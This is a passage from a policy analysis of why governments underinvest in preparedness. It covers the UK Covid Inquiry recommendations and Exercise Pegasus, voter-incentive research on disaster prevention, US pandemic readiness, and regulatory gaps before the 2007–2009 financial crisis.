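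Hallett is more cautious about a lack of openness, calling it a possible cause. The UK Government's *Annex A* acknowledges that the health department had not meant to publish the Cygnus report. The department released it with redactions. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not learn of Exercise Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. Private care providers could not learn from Cygnus either, although it had exposed doubts about their sector.

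Secrecy probably did the most damage where people who had not seen the report could have acted on it without waiting for ministers. A council, for example, could have discussed the discharge of patients with its local care homes. Only the government could have built a national testing system, so publication would have helped there only by putting pressure on ministers, and a technical report on influenza might not have attracted much attention in 2017.

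### The government's reply to the Inquiry

Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024. The Inquiry normally expects a published response within six months, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, and the UK Government replied two days early, on 16 January 2025. It said it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations, but it changed several and declined others. The table combines that reply with the progress report of July 2025.

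| What Hallett recommended | What the government did or promised |
|---|---|
| 1. Simpler structures under one ministerial committee, with the leader or deputy leader of the government in the chair | Set up the committee under the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister; marked as closed |
| 2. Cabinet Office leadership in place of lead departments | Kept lead departments and gave the Cabinet Office a joint role |
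| 3. A better approach to risk assessment | Agreed in large part; promised a review and a pilot |
| 4. One civil emergency strategy for the whole UK | Declined a single strategy as "unwieldy"; pointed to several other documents |
| 5. Better data, and research projects ready to start in a pandemic | Reported new data systems and research services |
| 6. A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Arranged one for autumn 2025, then annual national exercises from 2026 to 2030 |
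| 7. A report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six | Agreed to publish, but said a report on a large exercise might take up to 12 months |
| 8. A report to Parliament at least every three years, with costs, benefits and deadlines | Gave an annual statement; marked as closed |
| 9. Regular use of "red teams", outsiders who challenge plans | Promised a pilot in autumn 2025 and a wider scheme a year later |
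| 10. An independent body, set up by law, to examine preparedness | Declined; promised panels of outside experts from April 2026 |

The refusal to create an independent body is the most important departure. The UK Government argued that existing auditors and parliamentary committees already provide scrutiny, and it promised to publish the new panels' conclusions with an account of what it had done in response. That is an improvement on the secrecy around Cygnus. But the panels depend on the Cabinet Office instructing an academy to convene them, and the Cabinet Office also shares the lead on the risks they will examine. After 2017, a ministerial sub-committee and a readiness board stopped meeting without anyone outside government noticing. A future government could let the panels lapse in the same way, but it would have to change the law to abolish a statutory body.

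The government also seems to have closed Hallett's recommendation on reports to Parliament too early. Since November 2025 it has tracked the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, which the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) introduces. The UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry implementation dashboard user guide* defines "closed" as fully implemented. In 2024 Hallett criticised the government's first annual statement to Parliament for lacking a cost-benefit analysis and deadlines for action. The government closed the recommendation in July 2025 after another annual statement, but its description of that statement mentions neither.

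Scotland has addressed old lessons more directly. In the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a progress update from January 2026, ministers promised a "cold case" review, in which officials would reread past debrief reports and check that someone had dealt with each one.

### Exercise Pegasus and the new pandemic strategy

The British government held its next large pandemic rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Ministers called it the largest in the country's history, with every department taking part alongside the devolved governments and local forums (parliamentary record, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the harm.

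Exercise Pegasus avoided two weaknesses of Cygnus. The disease was, according to the UK Parliament, a new enterovirus from a fictional island, so participants could not simply follow their influenza plans. They also had to deal with the early weeks, when containment might still work. Ministers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

The UK Government used early findings from Pegasus in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which it had first promised for autumn 2025 and published on 25 March 2026. The strategy sets out aims up to 2030 and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which the Cygnus report had suggested reviewing almost nine years earlier. Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* put the funding at about £1 billion and reported that officials were drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill". The measures include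 expanding the ability to offer tests to the whole population, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*.

On paper, the government has dealt with the largest gap that Cygnus missed. Whether it has done so in practice will depend on how much of the money it spends, whether Parliament passes the bill, and whether laboratories can expand when tested. *Are we ready?* (2026), a November report by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on emergency planning in general, said that the government "appears complacent". It found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks on resilience, most of them unconnected to one another, much as Hallett had found for the years before Covid-19.

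The full findings of Pegasus are late by the Inquiry's three-month standard, which would have required them by the end of January 2026, counting from the last autumn exercise day. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the government had said it would aim for three months but might need up to 12, which would have meant the end of October 2026. The government then promised the report for winter 2026, 13 to 16 months after that last exercise day. No report appears to have come out by 5 December 2026.

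The government has a partial defence, because the recovery phase was due in the summer and it may have wanted one report on all four phases. Counting from that phase, a winter report would fall within 12 months, though probably not within three. The strategy also came out less than five months after the autumn sessions, within the six months Hallett allowed for an action plan. But she asked for the findings first so that outsiders could compare them with the plan. After Cygnus, the readiness board's work plan left out three of the agreed points. Without the full list of findings from Pegasus, councils and care providers cannot check which weaknesses the strategy has left out.

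## Why preparation loses the competition for public money

British officials ran short of staff for the work that followed Exercise Cygnus partly because preparation has to compete with everything else a government does. It often loses, even when it is very good value.

Suppose a programme costs £1 billion a year and would prevent a £60 billion loss from a disaster with a 3% chance of happening in any year. On average the programme saves £1.8 billion a year, so the country gains £800 million a year after costs. But the chance of the disaster happening within a four-year term is only about 11.5% (1 − 0.97⁴). Nearly nine times out of ten, a government that pays for the programme will spend £4 billion over its term and see no benefit. A government that cancels the programme can spend the £4 billion on hospitals or tax cuts and will probably leave office before anyone notices the difference.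 If five governments in a row did the same, there would still be a 54% chance that none of them faced the disaster.

If a disaster comes and the preparations work, voters see only a minor crisis. Some conclude that the government overreacted, as critics did after the influenza campaigns of 1976 and 2009.

All this assumes that voters judge governments by what they can see. Political scientists have tested that assumption, with conflicting results.

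### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

The best-known test is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Healy and Malhotra. They matched county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness, and of damage from floods, storms, earthquakes and other disasters. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness covered earlier spending on things like flood defences, firefighter training and hurricane plans.

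For each election, they added up each county's spending over the previous three years. To see whether the president's party did better when spending had risen, they compared each county with itself in other elections, allowing for national swings, the damage the county had suffered and how it had voted last time.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. The standard error implies a 95% range of about −0.34 to 0.07 for the preparedness coefficient, compared with an estimate of 0.45 for relief, so preparedness spending is unlikely to have brought a similar electoral reward.

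Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevents. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with a fall of about 0.105% in disaster damage during the next cycle. Nationally, preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle. By this estimate, an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Because a levee lasts for years, Healy and Malhotra then added the damage prevented in later cycles, after deductions for interest and wear, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

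The $15 estimate is imprecise. The standard error implies that the return over one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average, so the next dollar would bring less if governments fund the most urgent projects first. But the calculation covers only damage to property and crops, not deaths or injuries, and even the low end of the range would repay the cost within one cycle. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

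Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations for why voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it went to collective work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending was paid to individuals, so they could not tell whether voters would reward that too. Short memories did not seem to be the reason, since spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters were just as indifferent to large projects and to projects that a president had started and finished within one term. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters were unaware of the spending.

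### Support for prevention in surveys

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) write that lack of information may well be the explanation. Election results can show whether voters rewarded a policy, but not whether they wanted it.

Researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults about disaster spending in 2021, telling them that more of it might require higher taxes. 69% said prevention should take priority, and 20% said relief should. Prevention also had a clear majority among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

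They then asked each respondent to rate four imaginary governors seeking re-election. One had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, another had done the same for relief, and the other two had each declined to increase spending on one of these. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

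These results are compatible with the election data because respondents knew exactly what each governor had done, which real voters seldom do. Relief arrives when cameras are present and people need help, but few people hear about a new drainage channel.

People can also support prevention in a survey without having to pay for it. As a check, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of the preparedness measures that legislatures put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Because only 11 of these were preparedness measures, the result is evidence that preparedness is about as popular as other causes, but not that it is more popular. Supporters can also choose to propose a measure when voters are more likely to approve it. Californians approved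 $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control in 2006, a vote that Healy and Malhotra link to Hurricane Katrina the year before.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but that state legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness. A legislator who thinks nobody cares about flood defences has no reason to publicise them, and voters cannot reward work they never hear about. Short has since argued that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

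One hint that publicity works comes from Project Impact, a programme through which FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each in the late 1990s to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and residents. Healy and Malhotra report that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. FEMA had not chosen the communities at random, so something else may explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

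### Doubts that the benefit will arrive

People who favour prevention in general may still refuse to pay for a particular programme because they doubt it will deliver what it promises. Jacobs and Matthews tested this in *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012) with an imaginary reform of Social Security, the American public pension system. The reform would raise taxes and trim benefits a little now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some respondents read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others in 40. Jacobs and Matthews report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013) that support was nearly 20 percent higher among those given the five-year version.

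Impatience explained little of this difference. Timing mattered only to respondents who had little trust in government, and it mattered less to people who read that the reform was simple bookkeeping. The distrustful respondents worried that the plan would go wrong or that later politicians would spend the money on something else. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for long-term investments if the revenue went into a trust fund with a purpose fixed by law.

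Other researchers have confirmed that voters are fairly patient, but not that their patience depends on trust. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* (2021) describes an experiment in which people only slightly preferred quicker benefits, regardless of how much they trusted politics. Pension reforms also differ from flood barriers, because pensioners eventually find out whether the money is there, while residents behind a barrier may never learn whether it would have held. A distrustful voter therefore has even less evidence to judge a barrier by.

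UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory game that Talbot Andrews and colleagues used to study distrust. Some players were leaders who knew the cost of preventing a simulated disaster and could exaggerate it to the citizens who had to pay. Citizens contributed less when they knew that leaders would profit from exaggerating. The game had only 30 players, all students, but they played for real money.

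### Why well-informed voters may still get too little

Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a formal model in which fully rational voters get too little prevention. Voters in the model do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

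A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Of 100 incumbents, 80 are honest and 20 are self-serving and profit from large prevention contracts. At first, the honest ones fund a large programme half the time, when they think the danger justifies it, while the self-serving ones always do. That means 40 honest and 20 self-serving incumbents spend heavily, so a voter who sees heavy spending should put the chance that the incumbent is self-serving at one in three. For an unknown challenger, the chance is only one in five. A rational voter would therefore choose the challenger, even if the programme was worthwhile.

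Honest incumbents can foresee this, and many will hold back to keep their jobs. If only 8 of the 80 honest incumbents still spend heavily, 20 of the 28 heavy spenders are self-serving, so voters have even more reason to read heavy spending as a sign of bad motives. Eventually self-serving incumbents who want another term hold back as well. When everyone spends little, voters learn nothing about anybody's motives and have no reason to prefer a challenger, so they re-elect the incumbent.

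Voters cannot solve this problem by promising to reward prevention, because by election day the incumbent has already either spent the money or not, and voters can only decide who should govern next.

If Gailmard and Patty are right, telling voters that prevention saves money would do little good, because they already know that. They need a way to check where the money goes, such as a published plan, an outside audit or the kind of trust fund that Jacobs and Matthews tested.

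It is hard to say how often real elections work like this. The American county data fit the model, since preparedness won no votes, but the result would be the same if voters had never heard of the spending. The governors in the survey by Gilens and colleagues gained support by raising taxes for prevention, which counts against the model, and respondents did not find the risk of misspent funds an especially strong reason to prefer relief. But the model depends on voters suspecting politicians' motives, and the survey gave respondents little reason to suspect those of the governors.

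Living through a disaster may also help voters judge how well their government prepares. Bussell's *Shocks and Politics* (2025), a study of 13 countries in Africa and South Asia, argues that governments prepare where past disasters have affected many people and a strong opposition could remove those in power. Voters who have lived through a badly handled cyclone can compare it with how the government handles the next one. In the Indian state of Odisha, officials said that people who had been through a severe cyclone in 1999 readily evacuated before another in 2013, while people the first had missed were much more reluctant. Severe pandemics are too rare for most voters to make such a comparison.

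### Pandemic preparedness in the United States

The Strategic National Stockpile is the American government's reserve of drugs and medical supplies. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, officials sent out about three-quarters of the stockpile's N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. The government never fully replaced them, because masks had to compete for the stockpile's budget with drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox. In early March 2020, health officials said the stockpile had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic. If the administration had replaced the masks in 2012, it would have left office three years before they were needed.

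After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency funding for treatment and prevention in the United States and West Africa, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. Some of it went to the office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that prepares for outbreaks.

The same office ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza pandemic, from January to August 2019. The largest, on 13–16 August according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019), included federal, state and local officials as well as private companies. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China with international travellers. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) gives the scenario's toll as 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. The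 organisers concluded that the federal government did not have enough money to respond to a severe pandemic. Participants were also unsure which agency was responsible for what, and HHS had trouble getting accurate information to hospitals.

The final version of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists funding second among its key findings, after legal powers. HHS completed it in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. HuffPost, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. However, doing much in the five months after the main exercise would have been difficult. The stronger criticism concerns the previous ten years, when the shortage of masks was already known. A majority report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs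 Committee (2022) notes that experts had warned for decades of deficiencies in planning.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in September 2019 that pandemic influenza could cost the United States between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion, depending on its severity, and kill more than half a million people. The council used the figures to argue for faster ways of making vaccines. At the 3% annual chance that British officials used, even the lowest figure implies an average loss of about $12 billion a year. Preparation that prevented a tenth of that loss would be worth about $1.2 billion every year, whereas the Ebola money was a single emergency payment.

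Malhotra, writing in Good Authority, thought that politicians' incentives plausibly explained much of the country's poor readiness for Covid-19. The history of the mask stockpile fits that explanation. But federal agencies have many reasons for not fixing a shortage, and no one has shown that fear of voters was the main one in this case.

### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe such histories as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then cut back until the next one. The years since 2020 resemble this cycle. Congress approved trillions of dollars for the Covid-19 response and economic relief. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never fully funded the plan. Congress did create a permanent White House office for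 pandemic policy in 2022.

By the middle of 2025, under President Trump, that office had almost no staff. In March 2025 HHS moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health bodies, though courts blocked part of the cut. In August it began winding down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers had developed fastest against Covid-19. HHS had also announced about $500 million for an older vaccine technology, so the August decision was partly a change of method rather than a withdrawal.

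The cycle is less regular than the phrase suggests. In their county data, Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage led to more relief spending but had no detectable effect on preparedness spending, so after most disasters there was no surge of preparation to cut back later. Their national figures don't follow a simple cycle either. The table gives federal spending per person over the three years before each presidential election, in 2008 dollars.

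| Election | Relief | Preparedness without firefighting grants | Preparedness with firefighting grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Relief spending grew almost fourteenfold while spending on preparedness for natural disasters stayed low. The 2004 figures reflect the attacks of September 11, 2001. Grants to fire departments, most of them connected with terrorism, doubled total preparedness spending, but spending to prepare for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell by two-thirds. Alarm about terrorism seems to have worsened the neglect of natural disasters.

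Public opinion swings less widely than budgets. Support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points between Gilens and colleagues' 2021 survey and their repeat of it in 2023, but respondents still put prevention well ahead of relief. Concern about flood protection seems to have fallen more steeply after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, though, and some people may have worried less because repairs were under way.

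Some preparations survive neglect. Some of the Ebola money was still useful five years later, when the office it had supported was running Crimson Contagion. How long the benefits last depends partly on what a government buys. Masks and vaccines expire and staff need salaries every year, so pandemic preparedness suffers quickly when governments turn their attention elsewhere. A levee needs much less money once it is finished, but finishing it can take decades. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's defences and planned to complete it in 1978. Officials postponed completion to 1991 and later to 2008, so the project was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

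## When acting needs new law and industry resists: the 2007–2009 financial crisis

Some preparations cost taxpayers very little. A law on how to close a failing bank, or a ban on a dangerous kind of mortgage, mainly takes up the time of officials and legislators. Most of the cost falls on firms, which can object. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Britain had no such law for banks, although its authorities had known for about three years that they lacked a good way to deal with a failing one. The United States had no such ban, and its authorities hardly used the power they had over abusive mortgages. The crisis began with losses on American mortgages, spread as banks stopped lending to one another, and led governments on both sides of the Atlantic to rescue banks.

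### A gap in British law

Three bodies shared responsibility for financial stability in Britain: the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks. From 2004 they rehearsed emergencies together, including a cyberattack on the financial system and an influenza pandemic. One of the first exercises tested what they could do if a major financial institution ran short of cash.

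A bank whose loans are worth more than its debts can still run short of cash, and a temporary loan from the central bank may then save it. An insolvent bank owes more than it owns, so a loan only postpones the problem. The 2004 exercise did not directly test insolvency, but its organisers noted that thinking was undeveloped on how to handle an insolvent bank whose failure would endanger others, and on who would do it. The table traces that question using the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

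| Date | What the three authorities knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Recognised that they needed to work out how to handle an insolvent bank; the Treasury put other crisis planning first |
| 2005 | Concluded that the law in effect let them either allow a bank to fail or bail it out, and that this would not be enough in a crisis |
| December 2006 and March 2007 | Held more exercises and decided to develop a special insolvency procedure |
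| May 2007 | Agreed to write a consultation paper on changing the law |
| September 2007 | Faced a run on Northern Rock |
| October 2007 to January 2008 | Published a discussion paper, then a first consultation paper |
| February 2008 | Obtained emergency powers from Parliament and nationalised Northern Rock |
| February 2009 | Obtained permanent powers in the Banking Act 2009 |

The economy was doing well, so the Treasury did not treat the work as a priority. That was understandable, since few people in Britain foresaw the crisis. But a law of this kind can take years to prepare, and officials have that much time only while the banks are healthy. The Treasury's financial stability team was also small, with one senior civil servant and 16 other officials.

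The National Audit Office attributes the delay to the Treasury's priorities. It does not mention opposition from banks, and officials had not yet published a proposal for them to oppose.

### The run on Northern Rock

Northern Rock had become the fifth largest mortgage lender in Britain by offering cheap loans. Savers' deposits could not fund them all, so the bank borrowed from other banks and sold bundles of its mortgages to investors, a practice known as securitisation. These wholesale markets supplied more than 70% of its funding, compared with an average of about 50% for British banks. It had to keep finding new lenders to repay the old ones. In August 2007, banks that feared losses on American mortgages began holding on to their cash, and Northern Rock turned to the Bank of England for help.

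News of the emergency loan came out on 13 September. Customers queued outside the branches and withdrew £4.6 billion over the next few days.

Officials had no good way to close Northern Rock. British law gave depositors no special treatment, so in an ordinary insolvency they would have waited months for their savings alongside the other creditors. The Treasury and its advisers thought taxpayers might also lose between £2 billion and £10 billion. Winding the business down would have been difficult too, because the bank closed accounts by hand. It estimated that repaying everyone could take 10 to 12 weeks, with a likely error rate of 25%.

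The Treasury therefore promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits. The queues disappeared, but savers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The guarantees eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's debts. Nationalisation would have given the government control of the business it was supporting, but no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one. In this respect Britain was less ready for a bank failure than it was for Covid-19, when ministers had a draft bill.

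Parliament then acted quickly. It passed the first Act five months after the run and the permanent one after 17 months. In the three years before the run, the authorities had not got as far as a public consultation.

The new powers were soon useful. In September 2008 customers began withdrawing money from Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage bank. The FSA declared it in default on a Saturday, and by Monday the government had sold its deposits and branches to Abbey National and taken the rest into public ownership, without a further run. The National Audit Office considers the powers crucial to acting that quickly, though the authorities had also been watching Bradford & Bingley for some time and had learned from the earlier rescue.

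A better law might not have prevented the run on Northern Rock, which started when customers heard about the loan, before anyone had tried to close the bank. But it could have given the Treasury a way to end the run without guaranteeing tens of billions of pounds of a private company's debts.

### Regulating a profitable bank

The authorities could also have tried to make Northern Rock safer before it got into trouble. In May 2009 the Financial Times reported that they had learned from the 2004 exercise that Northern Rock was the weak link in British banking and that its collapse could spread to HBOS, then the country's largest mortgage lender (extract in Calculated Risk, *U.K.: FSA Aware of Northern Rock Risks in 2004*, 2009). Several people familiar with the matter said regulators had concluded they could not force the two banks to change.

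These sources were anonymous, and they spoke after both banks had collapsed, when it was easy to remember a vague concern as a clear warning. The National Audit Office says the exercises were meant to test the authorities' own plans and train their staff, and its account of the 2004 exercise names no bank. Such an exercise might expose a weakness in a particular bank, but it does not replace an inspection.

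If the newspaper was right, the regulators probably found it hard to act in 2004. The FSA could stop Bradford & Bingley from taking deposits in 2008 because the bank no longer met the conditions for doing so. In 2004, however, Northern Rock was growing and borrowing easily. A regulator who demanded that it shrink would have been asking shareholders to give up real profits because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

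The government remained similarly cautious after the rescue, when it had far more leverage. Northern Rock sold "Together" mortgages, which let customers borrow up to 125% of the value of their home. Between September 2007 and February 2008, while it depended on public support, the bank lent another £1.8 billion through these mortgages, about £1 billion of it to meet earlier commitments. The Treasury judged that the bank had to keep lending to preserve the business, but the auditors thought the Treasury could have sought stricter conditions. By the end of 2008, these mortgages made up about 30% of the bank's mortgage book and 75% of its repossessions.

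### The Federal Reserve's power over mortgages

The US central bank already had a suitable legal power. Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act in 1994 after complaints that lenders were selling homeowners, many of them elderly or poor, expensive loans they could not afford. The Act's own restrictions applied only to refinancing and home improvement loans, and only when the interest rate was more than 10 percentage points above the rate on comparable government debt or the fees were very high.

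But Congress also gave the Federal Reserve a much broader duty. The Fed "shall prohibit" practices that it finds unfair or deceptive in connection with any mortgage, as *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010) explains. This is a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis.

The Federal Reserve tightened the rules in December 2001. It lowered the interest threshold from 10 points above the government rate to 8, and made lenders count a costly form of credit insurance towards the limit on fees. Its economists had data suggesting that the Act's share of subprime first mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit records, would rise from 9% to 38%. But the Act covered only about 1% of subprime loans, probably in part because lenders changed their terms. A lender that had planned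 to charge 8.2 points above the government rate, for example, could charge 7.9 and avoid the restrictions.

Lenders largely stopped selling the insurance, which was the rule's one clear success. Meanwhile, subprime lending grew to about a fifth of new mortgages by 2005, and consumer groups kept reporting abuses to the Federal Reserve. Many subprime loans had a low introductory interest rate that rose after two years, so a borrower could afford the first payments but not the later ones.

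The Federal Reserve issued its next rule in July 2008, after the subprime market had shrunk significantly. This rule covered virtually the whole subprime market and required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, including at the highest payment due in the first seven years.

The FBI also gave a public warning in September 2004, when Chris Swecker, the head of its criminal division, said mortgage fraud could become an "epidemic". But the FBI had moved many agents from ordinary crime to terrorism after the September 11 attacks in 2001, which left fewer to investigate lenders and brokers.

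### The reasons for holding back

Federal Reserve officials gave three main reasons for not writing more rules, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024).

They doubted that anyone would enforce new rules. The Act applied to all mortgage lenders, but many of the big subprime lenders were not banks, and no regulator examined them regularly. This was only a partial excuse, because the Act let borrowers sue lenders who broke its rules, and some subprime lenders belonged to banking groups that the Federal Reserve did oversee.

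Officials also believed that dishonest lenders would find ways around any list of banned practices, and they preferred to pursue individual cases. The 2001 rule gives this argument some support, because lenders could easily avoid it. But they could do so because its threshold was so high that a small change in their prices kept them below it. The 2008 rule covered almost every subprime loan, so it was much harder to avoid.

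The third concern was that strict rules would cut off credit to people who had long struggled to get mortgages. Edward Gramlich, the Federal Reserve governor who dealt with these questions, gave the example of balloon loans, which end with one large payment. They can help a young borrower whose income is rising but ruin one whose income is not. Some borrowers would have noticed at once that a ban hurt them.

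Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the crisis, had shared many of these concerns. He later concluded that the Act was "probably the best method then available" for dealing with unsafe mortgages.

Pressure from lenders is not among these reasons. Federal Reserve leaders seem to have believed that markets largely controlled their own risks, so they probably needed little persuading to leave the industry alone. In 1999 Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, said that the private market in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) functioned "quite effectively" without regulation.

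### Disagreement over the causes

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011. Its *Conclusions* call the crisis avoidable, and HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* quotes the Commission as calling the Federal Reserve's lack of mortgage standards a "pivotal failure". But only the six Democrats on the panel supported the report. KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) notes that the four Republicans dissented.

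Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, objected that the majority's explanation was "too broad" and treated almost everything that had gone wrong as a cause. They pointed out that several European countries had housing bubbles too, under different regulators and rules. Peter Wallison, who wrote alone, blamed government housing policy for encouraging loans to people unlikely to repay them.

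The dissents bear on what a mortgage rule would have achieved. If cheap credit was abundant worldwide, an American ban on one type of loan might have diverted the money into something else. If federal housing policy was the main cause, the government was promoting the loans that its central bank was supposed to police. Either explanation makes it harder to argue that the Federal Reserve could have prevented the crisis on its own.

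It is easier to show that the Federal Reserve left the power mostly unused, and that using it would have spared some borrowers loans they could not repay. Much else was also wrong. American mortgages set off the panic, but Northern Rock, for example, borrowed more than 70% of its funds in wholesale markets and was in danger from anything that closed them.

### Concentrated costs and thinly spread benefits

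Bazerman and Watkins observed that a small group with something to lose can outweigh a large group with something to gain. Suppose a lending rule would cost ten banks a total of £500 million a year and save 25 million households £1 billion. Each bank would lose £50 million a year, which is enough to justify hiring lawyers, lobbyists and economists to fight the rule. Each household would gain £40, which hardly justifies spending an evening reading a consultation paper. Households may not notice even that gain if it comes from avoiding a rare crisis, whereas the banks would lose money every year.

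Banks also have the information that regulators need. In the 1990s American bank supervisors adopted an approach that relied heavily on banks' own systems for managing risk. This saved work and made sense if the systems were good, but it meant that supervisors learned about a bank's risks largely from the bank itself.

A regulator may also lose the firms it regulates. In 2004 the European Union required foreign financial firms to have a single supervisor for the whole group. America's five big investment banks could choose the Federal Reserve, the savings bank regulator or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, all five chose the SEC. By the end of 2008 all five had closed, merged or come under the Federal Reserve. Letting the banks choose gave all three agencies a reason not to be the strictest, though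 the banks' decision does not prove that they wanted the most lenient supervisor.

Countries compete in a similar way. When the British Treasury considered nationalising Northern Rock, it worried, among other things, about the effect on the country's reputation as an international financial centre.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (2009), by the International Monetary Fund economists Igan, Mishra and Tressel, compared American lenders' lobbying disclosures with the mortgages they made before the crisis. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded faster and resold a faster-growing share of their loans. Borrowers later fell behind on payments more often in the areas where those lenders had grown fastest.

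This fits the idea that lenders lobbied to protect risky business, but they may instead have thought their loans were safe and lobbied to keep making them. Disclosure forms list the subject of the lobbying and the amount spent, but not what the lobbyist asked for or whether the lobbying changed an official's decision. The study therefore links lobbying with risky lending but doesn't show that lobbying stopped any particular rule.

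In both countries, the better-documented obstacles are officials' own priorities and beliefs, which lobbying may have strengthened. Even without lobbying, an official who tightened the rules in 2004 would have faced immediate complaints from firms and borrowers.

### The 2026 warning about borrowing for AI

After the crisis, Parliament abolished the FSA and gave the Bank of England a Financial Policy Committee to look for dangers to the whole financial system. On 26 November 2026 the committee warned about technology companies' borrowing to build data centres for artificial intelligence. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

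The committee estimated that the largest cloud computing companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that these companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of those commitments, such as leases and guarantees for separate companies that own the data centres, do not appear on their balance sheets. If AI earns less than investors expect, it may be hard to tell who will bear the losses.

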